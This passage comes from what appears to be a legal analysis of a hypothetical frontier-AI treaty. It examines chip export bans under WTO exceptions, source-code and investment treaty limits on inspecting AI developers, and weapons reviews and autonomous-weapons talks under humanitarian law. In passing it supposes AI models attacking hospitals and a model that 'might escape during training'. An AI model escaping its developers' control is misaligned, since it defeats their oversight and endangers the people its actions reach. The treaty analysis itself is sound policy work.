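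State C would have a weaker case over cloud computing, which is a service. The equal-treatment rule in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) protects foreign services and the companies that supply them. Many of the agreement's other duties apply only in sectors that a member has agreed to open, and it has nothing as broad as the GATT's ban on export restrictions. A university in State C that wants to rent computing power from State A is a customer, not a supplier, so State C might struggle to name a rule that State A had broken. An AI company in State C that sells its services in State A, and needs State A's cloud to do so, would have a better complaint. China cited the GATS as well as the GATT in DS615, but no panel has considered the point.

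### Would the health defence work?

Article XX of the GATT lists general exceptions, including one for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". State A would have to show that the ban meets this description, and then that it applies the ban as the article's opening clause requires.

The WTO's case law is fairly favorable to governments that restrict trade to protect health. In 2001 its Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, upheld a French ban on asbestos. It held that each member may choose its own level of health protection and that a government may rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists. This would help State A, because experts disagree about AI's worst risks. A model that can shut down hospitals is plainly a danger to life, and State A could say it was protecting its own patients from models trained abroad.

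The harder test is whether the restriction is "necessary". Judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how badly it restricts trade, and then ask whether a milder measure would achieve the same result. As a milder measure, State C would propose that treaty members sell it enough chips for its hospitals and universities, and refuse only the quantities needed to train a frontier model.

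A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 shows that governments can draw such a line. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one of the rule's controls applies only when a data centre provides certain foreign companies with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule counts data centres that work as one together, which addresses an objection State A could raise, that buyers would split their orders to stay below any limit. The example treaty's ban on all advanced chips therefore looks wider than it needs to be.

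Even a necessary measure can fail under the opening clause, which forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries in the same conditions, as well as disguised restrictions on trade. The leading case is US–Shrimp (1998). The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to fit their nets with escape hatches for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, under the exception for conserving natural resources, but it found several faults in how the United States had gone about it:

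- It demanded essentially the same programme as its own, whether or not another method would have suited local conditions.
- It negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to do so with the four complainants.
- It gave some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and other countries four months.
- It gave countries that it refused no hearing and no written reasons.

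The United States then rewrote its guidelines to accept foreign programmes that were comparable in effectiveness, and kept negotiating. In 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised guidelines, although Malaysia and the United States still had not reached an agreement.

The example treaty does well on negotiation if its parties invite every country to join on the same terms, which the United States failed to do with the shrimp exporters. But its supply ban is inflexible because it depends only on whether a country has joined. State C would lose its chip supply even if it licensed and tested frontier models as strictly as State A does, and a panel would probably find that unjustifiable.

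Copying the Montreal Protocol's escape clause would largely solve the problem. The parties could supply any non-party that has comparable safeguards, after giving it a hearing and written reasons for their decision. They could reasonably insist on verification, since a licensing law does little good if nobody can tell whether a country enforces it. They would also have to avoid making exceptions for friendly countries. Brazil defended a ban on imported retreaded tyres on health grounds, but lost the case in 2007 partly because it had exempted its regional trading partners for reasons unrelated to health.

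### What counts as a security emergency?

Article XXI of the GATT is a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from a trade agreement to protect its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) covers action that a member "considers necessary" for that purpose, if it falls under one of three headings.

The heading on **nuclear materials** covers uranium and the like. It does not cover chips.

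The heading on **military supplies** covers trade in arms, and trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, think this is the proper test for peacetime controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. On their reading, State A must prove that the goods are traded for military use. It could prove this for chips going to State C's army, and perhaps for chips going to a company that trains models for the army, but not for chips going to the hospital. Svetlicinii and Su also worry that the test is too easy to abuse, because paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information for security reasons, so a panel may have little evidence to examine.

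The last heading, **war or other emergency in international relations**, has produced nearly all the case law. No panel had interpreted Article XXI before 2019, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025). The first panel report to do so was the WTO's *Russia* (2019), which lawyers usually call Russia–Transit. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, or forcing them to detour through Belarus. Russia replied that the panel had no power to review the measures because Russia alone could judge its security needs.

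The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three headings exist to limit a government's discretion, and would be pointless if the same government could decide whether they applied. The panel therefore decides, as a question of fact, whether there is an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state", so ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.

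A government has more freedom once an emergency exists. It may generally decide for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and can't relabel commercial interests as security interests. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely it must explain the interest at stake. The measure only has to be a plausible way of protecting that interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was close to the core meaning of "emergency".

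Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test in Saudi Arabia–IPRs (2020). It had cut off relations with Qatar in 2017, and Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect a Qatari sports broadcaster from piracy. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, and that keeping the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly connected to it. But the panel saw no connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates. Saudi Arabia appealed, the two countries later settled, and the WTO never adopted the report.

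The United States lost five cases in December 2022. Four concerned its tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it defended by pointing to a worldwide glut that threatened its producers. The panels did not think the glut was grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The fifth concerned a rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled as coming from China, which the United States defended by citing China's crackdown on freedoms in Hong Kong. The panel took the concern seriously but required something close to a breakdown in relations, and found that the United States was still trading and cooperating with Hong Kong in many ways.

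By this standard, fear of what AI might do is not an emergency. State A would be in much the same position as the United States was over Hong Kong, seriously worried about a country it otherwise dealt with normally. The example treaty's ban would also be hard to justify because it would be permanent, and Russia–Transit requires a government to take the measure during the emergency.

The defence would be much stronger after a disaster. If State A had stayed out of the treaty and its model had just killed patients in State B, State B could cite a real crisis to justify ending chip sales to State A. It might also be able to justify ending sales to State C if it could show that traders there were reselling chips to State A. Cutting off every non-party would be much harder to justify.

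### Can each state judge for itself?

The United States has never accepted these rulings. It reads "which it considers" as covering everything that follows, including the three headings, which would leave a panel nothing to review. In response to the 2022 reports, it said the WTO has "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to threats to its security (quoted in Hrynkiv, *Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law*).

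Some history supports the American reading of Article XXI. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint by a large majority. The British delegate said that every country must be the final judge of its own security. The Russia–Transit panel also conceded that the article's grammar allows the American reading.

The panel's answer is still the better one, because a list of conditions would serve little purpose if each party could decide for itself whether it had met them. On the American reading, any member could escape any GATT obligation by invoking security. The panel also found in the negotiating records that the drafters wanted to leave governments "some latitude", but limited it to the listed circumstances to prevent abuse.

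Some governments are already tempted to use the exception more freely. *European Parliament Cites GATT Article XXI as Justification for Trade Deal* describes how the Parliament added a passage to legislation favouring American goods, claiming that Russia's war justified the unequal treatment. The piece says a panel would be unlikely to agree, and warns that other governments will take the passage as permission to do the same.

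In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the security exceptions in the GATT, the GATS and the WTO's intellectual property agreement (*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, 2026). *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains that a panel would then only record that a government had invoked an exception, without reviewing its use. Three-quarters of the members would have to approve the interpretation, which seems unlikely.

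In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, Maruyama and Wolff (2023) suggest a compromise in which panels would not judge security claims, but any country hurt by a security measure could immediately raise its own trade barriers in return. This would at least be predictable for the example treaty's parties, who could keep the chip ban without proving an emergency and would know that State C was entitled to retaliate.

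### A decision by the Security Council

Paragraph (c) of Article XXI allows a member to act "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security. A binding Security Council decision would create such an obligation, but the example treaty does not, however many states join it.

The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 already requires every state to control exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. Svetlicinii and Su note that some scholars have suggested Japan could rely on it to defend its controls on exports to South Korea. If the Council similarly ordered states not to supply advanced chips to countries without safeguards for frontier AI, State A would have the strongest defence available and wouldn't have to prove an emergency. Duties under the UN Charter also prevail over those under other treaties.

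The Security Council has only begun to discuss AI safety, and each of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Two of them, the United States and China, would be very unlikely to vote to cut off their own supply of chips. Paragraph (c) could therefore help the parties restrict trade with a smaller state that stays outside the treaty, but not with the non-parties most likely to train a dangerous model.

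### Countermeasures

If none of these exceptions fits, State A might call the chip ban a countermeasure. But a countermeasure has to respond to a breach, and State C was free to stay out of the AI treaty.

Even if State C had broken the law, for instance by carelessly letting a model attack State A's hospitals, Mexico–Soft Drinks (2006) would make it harder for State A to justify restricting trade in response. Mexico had taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and said it was responding to American breaches of a separate trade agreement, NAFTA. It relied on an exception in Article XX for measures that secure compliance with "laws or regulations". The Appellate Body held that those words mean a member's domestic law and don't include another country's international obligations. It reasoned that WTO judges would otherwise have to decide whether a country had broken NAFTA,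 which is not their job.

Some scholars reply that the ruling only interpreted one exception, and that WTO members never gave up their general right to use trade measures against breaches of other treaties. They think it would be odd if more than 160 states had given up that right without saying so. The argument is respectable, but governments seem wary of testing it. When Qatar challenged the measures against it, Saudi Arabia and its allies defended them as countermeasures in an aviation dispute at the International Court of Justice, but Saudi Arabia does not appear to have made that argument to the WTO panel.

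### Asking for a waiver

The parties could avoid the litigation by asking the WTO for a waiver in advance. Three-quarters of the members can waive an obligation in "exceptional circumstances", though in practice they look for consensus. A waiver must have an end date, and the members review it every year.

The best precedent is the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003 to stop rebel groups from funding civil wars with diamonds. Its participants certify shipments of rough diamonds and refuse to trade in them with non-participants, much as the example treaty does with chips. In May 2003 the WTO waived Articles I and XI, along with a related rule on quotas, for the members that had asked, and it has extended the waiver several times since. The decision left open whether the diamond ban would have been lawful without the waiver, so members did not admit a breach by asking for one.

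A waiver for chips would be much harder to get than the one for conflict diamonds. Hardly anyone wanted to defend that trade, and the countries that stayed out were not major powers. A chip waiver would need the countries it was meant to exclude to support it, or at least not object. WTO members are also struggling to agree on anything. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) quotes Norway's ambassador in October: "Are we stuck? Yes."

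The parties should still ask, because even a failed request would help to show the good-faith negotiation that US–Shrimp demands.

### What could a non-party actually do about it?

Until 2019, a member that lost a WTO case had to comply or face authorised retaliation. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and it has had too few since December 2019. The United States was already blocking every appointment by then, and it did so for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

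A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The appeal is never decided, so the WTO never adopts the panel's report and the winner gets no permission to retaliate. The United States did this with the 2022 rulings. China, the European Union and a number of other members, but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If State A and State C both belonged to that group, a dispute over the chip ban could reach a final ruling.

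Governments still bring cases to the WTO. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). But a complaint about chips may achieve little, as DS615, China's case against the United States, shows. China has expanded the complaint three times since 2022. It alleges that the United States wants to preserve its technological lead, and that American rules presume approval for sales to some other countries but usually deny sales to listed Chinese companies. In a letter about the case, USTR, the American trade office, maintained that the WTO can't review national security questions. The dispute had still not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026.

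Meanwhile the US has expanded its controls to target Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries because they can't buy them. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says its November 2026 rule is meant to stop these companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide and covers a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose and later changes its customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will be diverted from there, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

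The example treaty's parties could enforce their cloud ban in the same way, by putting conditions on the chips instead of policing every rental contract. This is easier to administer, but it would turn State C's weak claim about services into a strong claim about goods.

State C would more likely retaliate without WTO authorization. In 2023, after the United States and its allies had restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. A holdout that controlled something the parties needed could do them more damage through such export controls than by winning a WTO case.

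## Would trade and investment agreements obstruct inspection and licensing of AI developers?

The chip ban would bring the example treaty's parties into conflict with countries outside it. The licensing and inspection clauses could also make the parties break existing agreements with one another. Several trade agreements forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, and many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation from a government that shuts it down.

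Trade and investment agreements probably wouldn't stop State A from inspecting a particular developer for a stated reason. They could make it harder to routinely collect every developer's code, and expensive to close a laboratory that officials had promised to leave open.

### The ban on demanding source code

Source code is the instructions that programmers write. Software companies wanted trade rules to protect it because they feared that China and other countries would require them to hand over their code to enter the market, and then pass it to local rivals.

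The clause most relevant to frontier AI is Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), published by Global Affairs Canada as *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. No member country may require "the transfer of, or access to," source code owned by a person or company from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. But a regulator or court may demand the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it guards against leaks.

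The United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form on 1 July 2026. The digital chapter was still fully binding in October, with annual reviews due until 2036, according to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) by ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals. ICPA found no completed panel report on the chapter, so the clause is untested.

Other agreements differ in what they protect and in how much they let regulators see:

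- **The trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP)**, which is in force without the United States, has a narrower ban. Article 14.17, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, covers only "mass-market software" and leaves out software used for critical infrastructure. A chatbot sold to millions of people probably qualifies as mass-market, but a model that a company uses only internally does not. Unlike the USMCA, the article has no express exception for regulators.
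- **The US–Indonesia deal** has a broader ban. The text in World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026) forbids Indonesia to make American companies hand over "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. It copies the USMCA's exception for regulators. The deal takes effect only 90 days after both governments confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures, unless they choose another date.
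- **The US–Malaysia deal** of October 2025 has almost the same ban but more exceptions, including one for critical infrastructure, as Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* shows. In March 2026 Malaysia's trade minister called the deal void, because the US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs behind it. RANE's *Malaysia, U.S. Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reported that neither side had given formal notice of termination, which left the deal's status unclear.
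- **The EU–Singapore agreement**, in force since February 2026, gives regulators the most freedom. Under Article 11 of the *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, they may demand code "either prior to or following" a sale to enforce laws with legitimate public policy objectives. The footnotes include "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among those objectives.
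- **The WTO electronic commerce text** should not obstruct inspection, because negotiators removed its source-code clause. The journalist Kanth attributes the removal to the Biden administration. Some 66 countries agreed in March 2026 to bring the text into force among themselves, without the United States. Its security exception copies the older WTO ones.

Licensing causes fewer problems than inspection. The EU–Singapore agreement, for example, bars governments from requiring prior authorisation *solely* because a company provides its service online, but a footnote allows licensing on other policy grounds. The danger posed by a very large training run would be such a ground.

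### An order for training code and weights

Suppose State A and State D have both joined the example treaty and also have a trade agreement that contains the USMCA's clause. A company from State D has trained a frontier model under a licence from State A. State A's regulator suspects that the training run used more computation than the licence allowed. It orders the company to hand over its training code and the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The company may not sell the model in State A until it complies.

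1. **Does a foreign company own the software?** Yes, so the clause applies. It would not protect State A's own companies, and probably not a subsidiary set up under State A's law if the subsidiary owned the code.
2. **Is this source code or an algorithm?** The training code is. The weights are doubtful.
3. **Is the order a condition for sale or use?** Yes, because the company cannot sell the model until it complies. If inspectors had instead used a general power to enter data centres, with a fine for refusal, the company would find this harder to show.
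4. **Does the exception for regulators apply?** It should, because the regulator is investigating one model for a stated reason. A rule that every developer must deposit its code with the government would be much harder to describe as a "specific" inspection.
5. **Who will see the code?** The exception covers disclosure to State A's regulator. The example treaty does not specify who employs its inspectors. If they work for an international agency, the company could argue that showing them the code goes beyond the exception.
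6. **If the exception fails, does another apply?** State A could argue that the order is necessary to protect human life, using a general exception that the USMCA borrows from WTO services law. It could also invoke national security. Li and Kasap (2025), in *National security and intellectual property protection of critical technologies*, note that recent trade agreements often omit the specific conditions found in the WTO's security exceptions, which panels have interpreted strictly.

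The order for the training code is therefore probably lawful if State A's own regulator makes it and keeps the code confidential.

### Are weights source code?

Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes them. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The program that runs a trained model sets out those steps, and the weights are the numbers the program uses. A company could still argue that the model fits the definition, because it turns a question into an answer through a fixed series of calculations. But the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and developers store weights in separate files.

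The company's better argument is about the clause's purpose. Weights are more valuable to a rival than training code, because they are the finished product, while a rival that stole only the code would still need to pay for a huge training run. It would be odd for the clause to protect the code but not the weights. However, a tribunal has to start with the clause's wording, which favours State A.

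The industry's own language also suggests that weights are separate from source code and algorithms. In a comment to the US government quoted in Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google and Meta, objected to forced disclosure of "source code, algorithms, model weights and training data". ICPA thinks companies may seek a side letter or interpretive statement on weights, but has found no proposed text.

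Read literally, the Indonesian deal would let Indonesia inspect an American developer's code but not its weights. Weights are almost certainly "proprietary knowledge", so the ban covers them, but the exception for regulators mentions only source code and algorithms. The negotiators probably didn't intend this, and a few extra words in the exception would fix it.

### Do the exceptions leave enough room for oversight?

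Critics think the exceptions apply too late. In a July 2026 letter (Rep. Schakowsky's office, 2026), Schakowsky and Senator Elizabeth Warren argue that the USMCA already prevents governments from requiring source code outside open investigations, which makes it harder to regulate companies before they cause harm. They want any revised agreement to drop the clause. Jayapal (2025), another Democratic member of Congress, wrote that it undermines AI regulation and right-to-repair laws. Bot Populi, a website critical of large technology companies, argues that AI is now so widespread that any ban on requiring source code would threaten accountability.

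The case for the exceptions rests mainly on their wording. The USMCA's list includes "inspection" and "examination" as well as "investigation", and a regulator can examine a product without suspecting an offence. The clause also leaves governments free to require safety tests, incident reports and records of how much computation a company used, since none of these is source code.

The defenders are right about inspecting a single model, though the critics have a point about routine collection. The phrase "prior to or following" in the EU–Singapore agreement settles a question that the USMCA leaves open. Parties to the example treaty whose trade agreements contain the older clause could adopt the newer wording, or at least agree that checking a licence application counts as a specific examination.

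### Trade secrets

The WTO's intellectual property agreement, known as TRIPS, protects companies' secrets even where no source-code clause applies. Article 39 covers information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished model weights would usually qualify. Governments must enable the owner to prevent others from acquiring, using or disclosing the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices".

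Article 39 doesn't forbid inspection, because an inspector acting under a public safety law is not engaged in dishonest commerce. Inspection would become a problem if State A passed the weights to a local competitor. The article also requires governments to protect certain secret test data that companies submit to get new medicines and farm chemicals approved. That rule does not extend to AI, but it shows that secrecy and prior approval can coexist.

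Regulators also have reason to doubt some claims of secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, so companies simply assert that it does. In one American case, supposedly proprietary breathalyser software turned out to consist mostly of general algorithms. State A should therefore let inspectors examine algorithms confidentially before deciding which are trade secrets.

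The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how inspections can protect trade secrets. Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their formulas and processes, so the convention requires inspectors to be no more intrusive than necessary and to sign secrecy agreements. In a challenge inspection, which one party requests because it suspects another, the inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not breach the convention.

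AI inspectors could similarly run agreed tests on the company's machines and take away only the results. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes non-disclosure agreements and phased disclosure, in which what a company must reveal next depends on whether earlier disclosures suggested a problem. Phased disclosure would also fit the necessity test in human rights law, under which inspectors should check the computation records before the code.

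The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts its inspecting organisation from liability when staff leak secrets. This weakness would matter more for AI, because a stolen copy of a model's weights is the whole product, whereas a glimpse of a chemical plant isn't enough to build one. The example treaty should forbid inspectors to copy weights and provide compensation for leaks.

### Claims by foreign investors

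Under the trade rules, the company in the example would have to persuade State D's government to complain. Investment treaties often let a foreign company bring its own claim, usually before three arbitrators, who normally award money rather than order a government to reverse its decision.

Suppose the company from State D owns a laboratory and a data centre in State A. State A refuses to license the company's next training run and later orders the laboratory to close. To bring a claim, the company needs an investment treaty that covers it, and many important pairs of states have none. The United States and China, for example, have no investment treaty with each other. The USMCA does not let investors bring new claims between the United States and Canada, and it generally limits expropriation claims between the United States and Mexico to direct seizures. The company must also have made an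 investment. A working data centre counts, but a plan to build one probably does not.

The investor's first claim would be **indirect expropriation**, meaning that State A destroyed the value of its property but left it the title. The refused licence is unlikely to qualify, because the data centre can still rent its chips to banks and universities. The permanent closure of a specialised laboratory is a more serious loss. However, tribunals generally accept that non-discriminatory, proportionate regulation made in good faith to protect the public is not expropriation. Many newer treaties contain a similar rule, with an exception for rare circumstances.

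Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016) is the best precedent for State A. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packets and allowed only one version of each brand. The tribunal rejected all the company's claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. The tribunal held that Uruguay could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty without repeating the research. The example treaty could help State A in the same way, although the science on AI is much less settled than the science on smoking.

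Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a government can still end up paying companies when it suddenly reverses a policy. Germany extended the operating lives of its reactors in 2010, then reversed course after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and ordered some to close at once. The Swedish company Vattenfall claimed more than €4 billion under an energy investment treaty. The arbitrators never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty, because in 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion, including some €1.4 billion to Vattenfall. By then, Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the companies were entitled to some compensation under national law. The case is therefore weak evidence of what investment law requires.

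The company's second claim would be that State A denied it **fair and equitable treatment**. Tribunals ask whether officials acted arbitrarily, refused the investor a hearing or broke a specific promise. Philip Morris lost on this too. Uruguay had made no such promise, and the tribunal thought a tobacco company should have expected stricter regulation. An AI developer should expect regulation too, given the industry's own warnings. But if State A's ministers had sought the company's investment by assuring it in writing that it could train models there for ten years, its claim would be much stronger.

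State A can reduce the risk by applying the same rules to its own companies, giving reasons for refusals, and stating in every licence that it may be withdrawn if new evidence of danger emerges. The treaty's parties could also agree to exclude investor claims over AI safety decisions, as the CPTPP already lets its members do for tobacco control. This exclusion would not bind non-parties, so a company from State C could still sue State A under any investment treaty between the two states.

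## How would an AI treaty relate to the law of armed conflict?

The example treaty's fifth clause applies the treaty's limits to armies as well as companies, and armies must already follow international humanitarian law. The two would rarely conflict, because humanitarian law mostly governs what a commander does with an AI system during a war, while the treaty governs whether anyone may train the model at all. Inspections of military data centres would cause more friction. Neither the treaty nor humanitarian law would entitle a state to bomb a data centre for being unlicensed.

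### What a commander must already do

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the relevant rules. The United States, Israel and India have not joined it, but its central rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

Suppose a commander has an AI system that analyses phone records and drone footage and recommends people and buildings to attack.

- **Distinction.** The commander may attack only fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. A system that identifies fighters by their phone contacts may flag a pharmacist who talks to them every day. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the commander must presume that they are, so a high score from the software does not settle the matter.
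- **Proportionality.** The commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but somebody still has to judge how many deaths would be excessive. The estimate may also be out of date if the system counted people at noon and the strike is at midnight.
- **Precautions.** The commander must do everything feasible to check the target, choose the means of attack that will least endanger civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If there is time to compare the recommendation with other intelligence, the commander has to do so.

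Precautions are harder to take with a weapon that selects its own targets after launch, because the commander may have no chance to reconsider. The commander must therefore limit where the weapon can go, how long it can operate, and what it can attack. If nobody can predict well enough how it will behave within those limits, the commander cannot make the judgments the law requires and should not launch it.

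The law of armed conflict does not generally favour humans over machines. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 80/57, 2025) recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. The duty to take precautions might require a commander to use a more accurate system if one is available.

### Reviewing weapons before a war

Article 36 of the Protocol comes closest to what the example treaty does, because it applies in peacetime and covers weapons development. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

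The review should establish for commanders the conditions in which a system works. If reviewers tested a targeting system only in open desert, they would need to review it again before a commander used it in a crowded city. They would also need to do so if engineers retrained the system, since retraining may change how it behaves.

A general-purpose model is probably not a weapon by itself. It is more likely to need a legal review once an army connects it to targeting or builds it into a tool for cyberattacks. The reviewers consider whether the army could use the system lawfully, but they do not have to consider whether the model might escape during training or whether a terrorist might steal and use it. They also do not have to publish their findings or show them to other governments.

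Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, civilians and combatants keep the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. In the nuclear weapons proceedings, Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant, but the ICJ held that it still applied.

Under the clause, the lack of a treaty on a particular AI system does not leave a commander free to use it in any way they choose. Some campaigners think the clause goes further and already forbids machines to decide whom to kill. That is a lot to derive from such general words, and the Court did not find a ban on nuclear weapons in them.

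### A military model and a military data centre

Suppose State A's army wants to train a model to plan operations, and the training run would exceed the example treaty's compute threshold. The army would need a licence and probably also a weapons review. Licensing officials would assess whether the training run is safe, while weapons reviewers would assess whether the army could use the resulting model lawfully, so a model could pass either review and fail the other.

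If the officials refuse the licence, the army might argue that the model would have made its attacks more accurate and saved civilians. This may be a good policy argument, but it does not create a conflict between the two bodies of law. The duty to take precautions applies to a commander's choice among available means, and it does not oblige a state to build better ones.

If inspectors want to enter the army's data centre, their access depends on the example treaty, because humanitarian law neither gives them a right to enter nor lets State A keep them out. State A will worry that they will see war plans or gather information for a missile strike. As with a company's data centre, inspectors may need only the computation records, not the army's data. The treaty's inspection clause should state this explicitly, because it currently makes no allowance for military secrets.

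If a war begins while inspectors are inside a data centre, humanitarian law protects them as civilians. The data centre itself may be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, the attacker would have to weigh that advantage against the expected harm to the inspectors and to any hospital that relied on the same servers. Whether inspections must continue during the war depends on whether the treaty remains in force.

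### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed for more than a decade whether humanitarian law needs new rules for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They have done so mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons.

Most supporters of a new protocol want a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban some systems, such as those that nobody can use without violating humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross would also ban unpredictable systems and those designed to attack people. The second tier would regulate other systems, for instance by limiting what they target and where and how long they operate.

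The General Assembly has supported these talks by large margins. In December 2024 it passed a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and China, India and Israel were among the abstainers. A year later, the Assembly passed Resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution in October 2026.

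There is less support for a treaty than these votes suggest. Resolution 80/57 only called on the Convention's parties to work towards completing a set of draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could vote for it and still oppose a binding agreement.

In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next step was the Convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising reporting by The Guardian, describes a proposal from an Ireland-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, that would have given negotiators 25 days in 2027 to draft a protocol.

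The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (AFP, in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

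*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the conference's last night. The majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 both were gone. The UN Secretary-General had asked the conference in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

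Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are spreading faster than the law is developing. Nigeria's defence minister, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), said the weapons are becoming accessible well beyond a few advanced states. He wanted rules that preserve human control and reassure governments that restraint will not endanger them. Others argue on moral grounds that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

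The opponents say that existing law is enough. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. The United Kingdom, which did not join the Irish statement, has also relied on existing law. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in 2025 because it objects to global governance of AI. Advocacy groups suspect that the leading military powers simply want to develop the weapons without restrictions.

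The opponents' argument is reasonable for the first tier, because a ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law mostly repeats existing law. It is weaker for the second tier, because existing rules don't specify how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision, and two careful commanders could reach very different answers.

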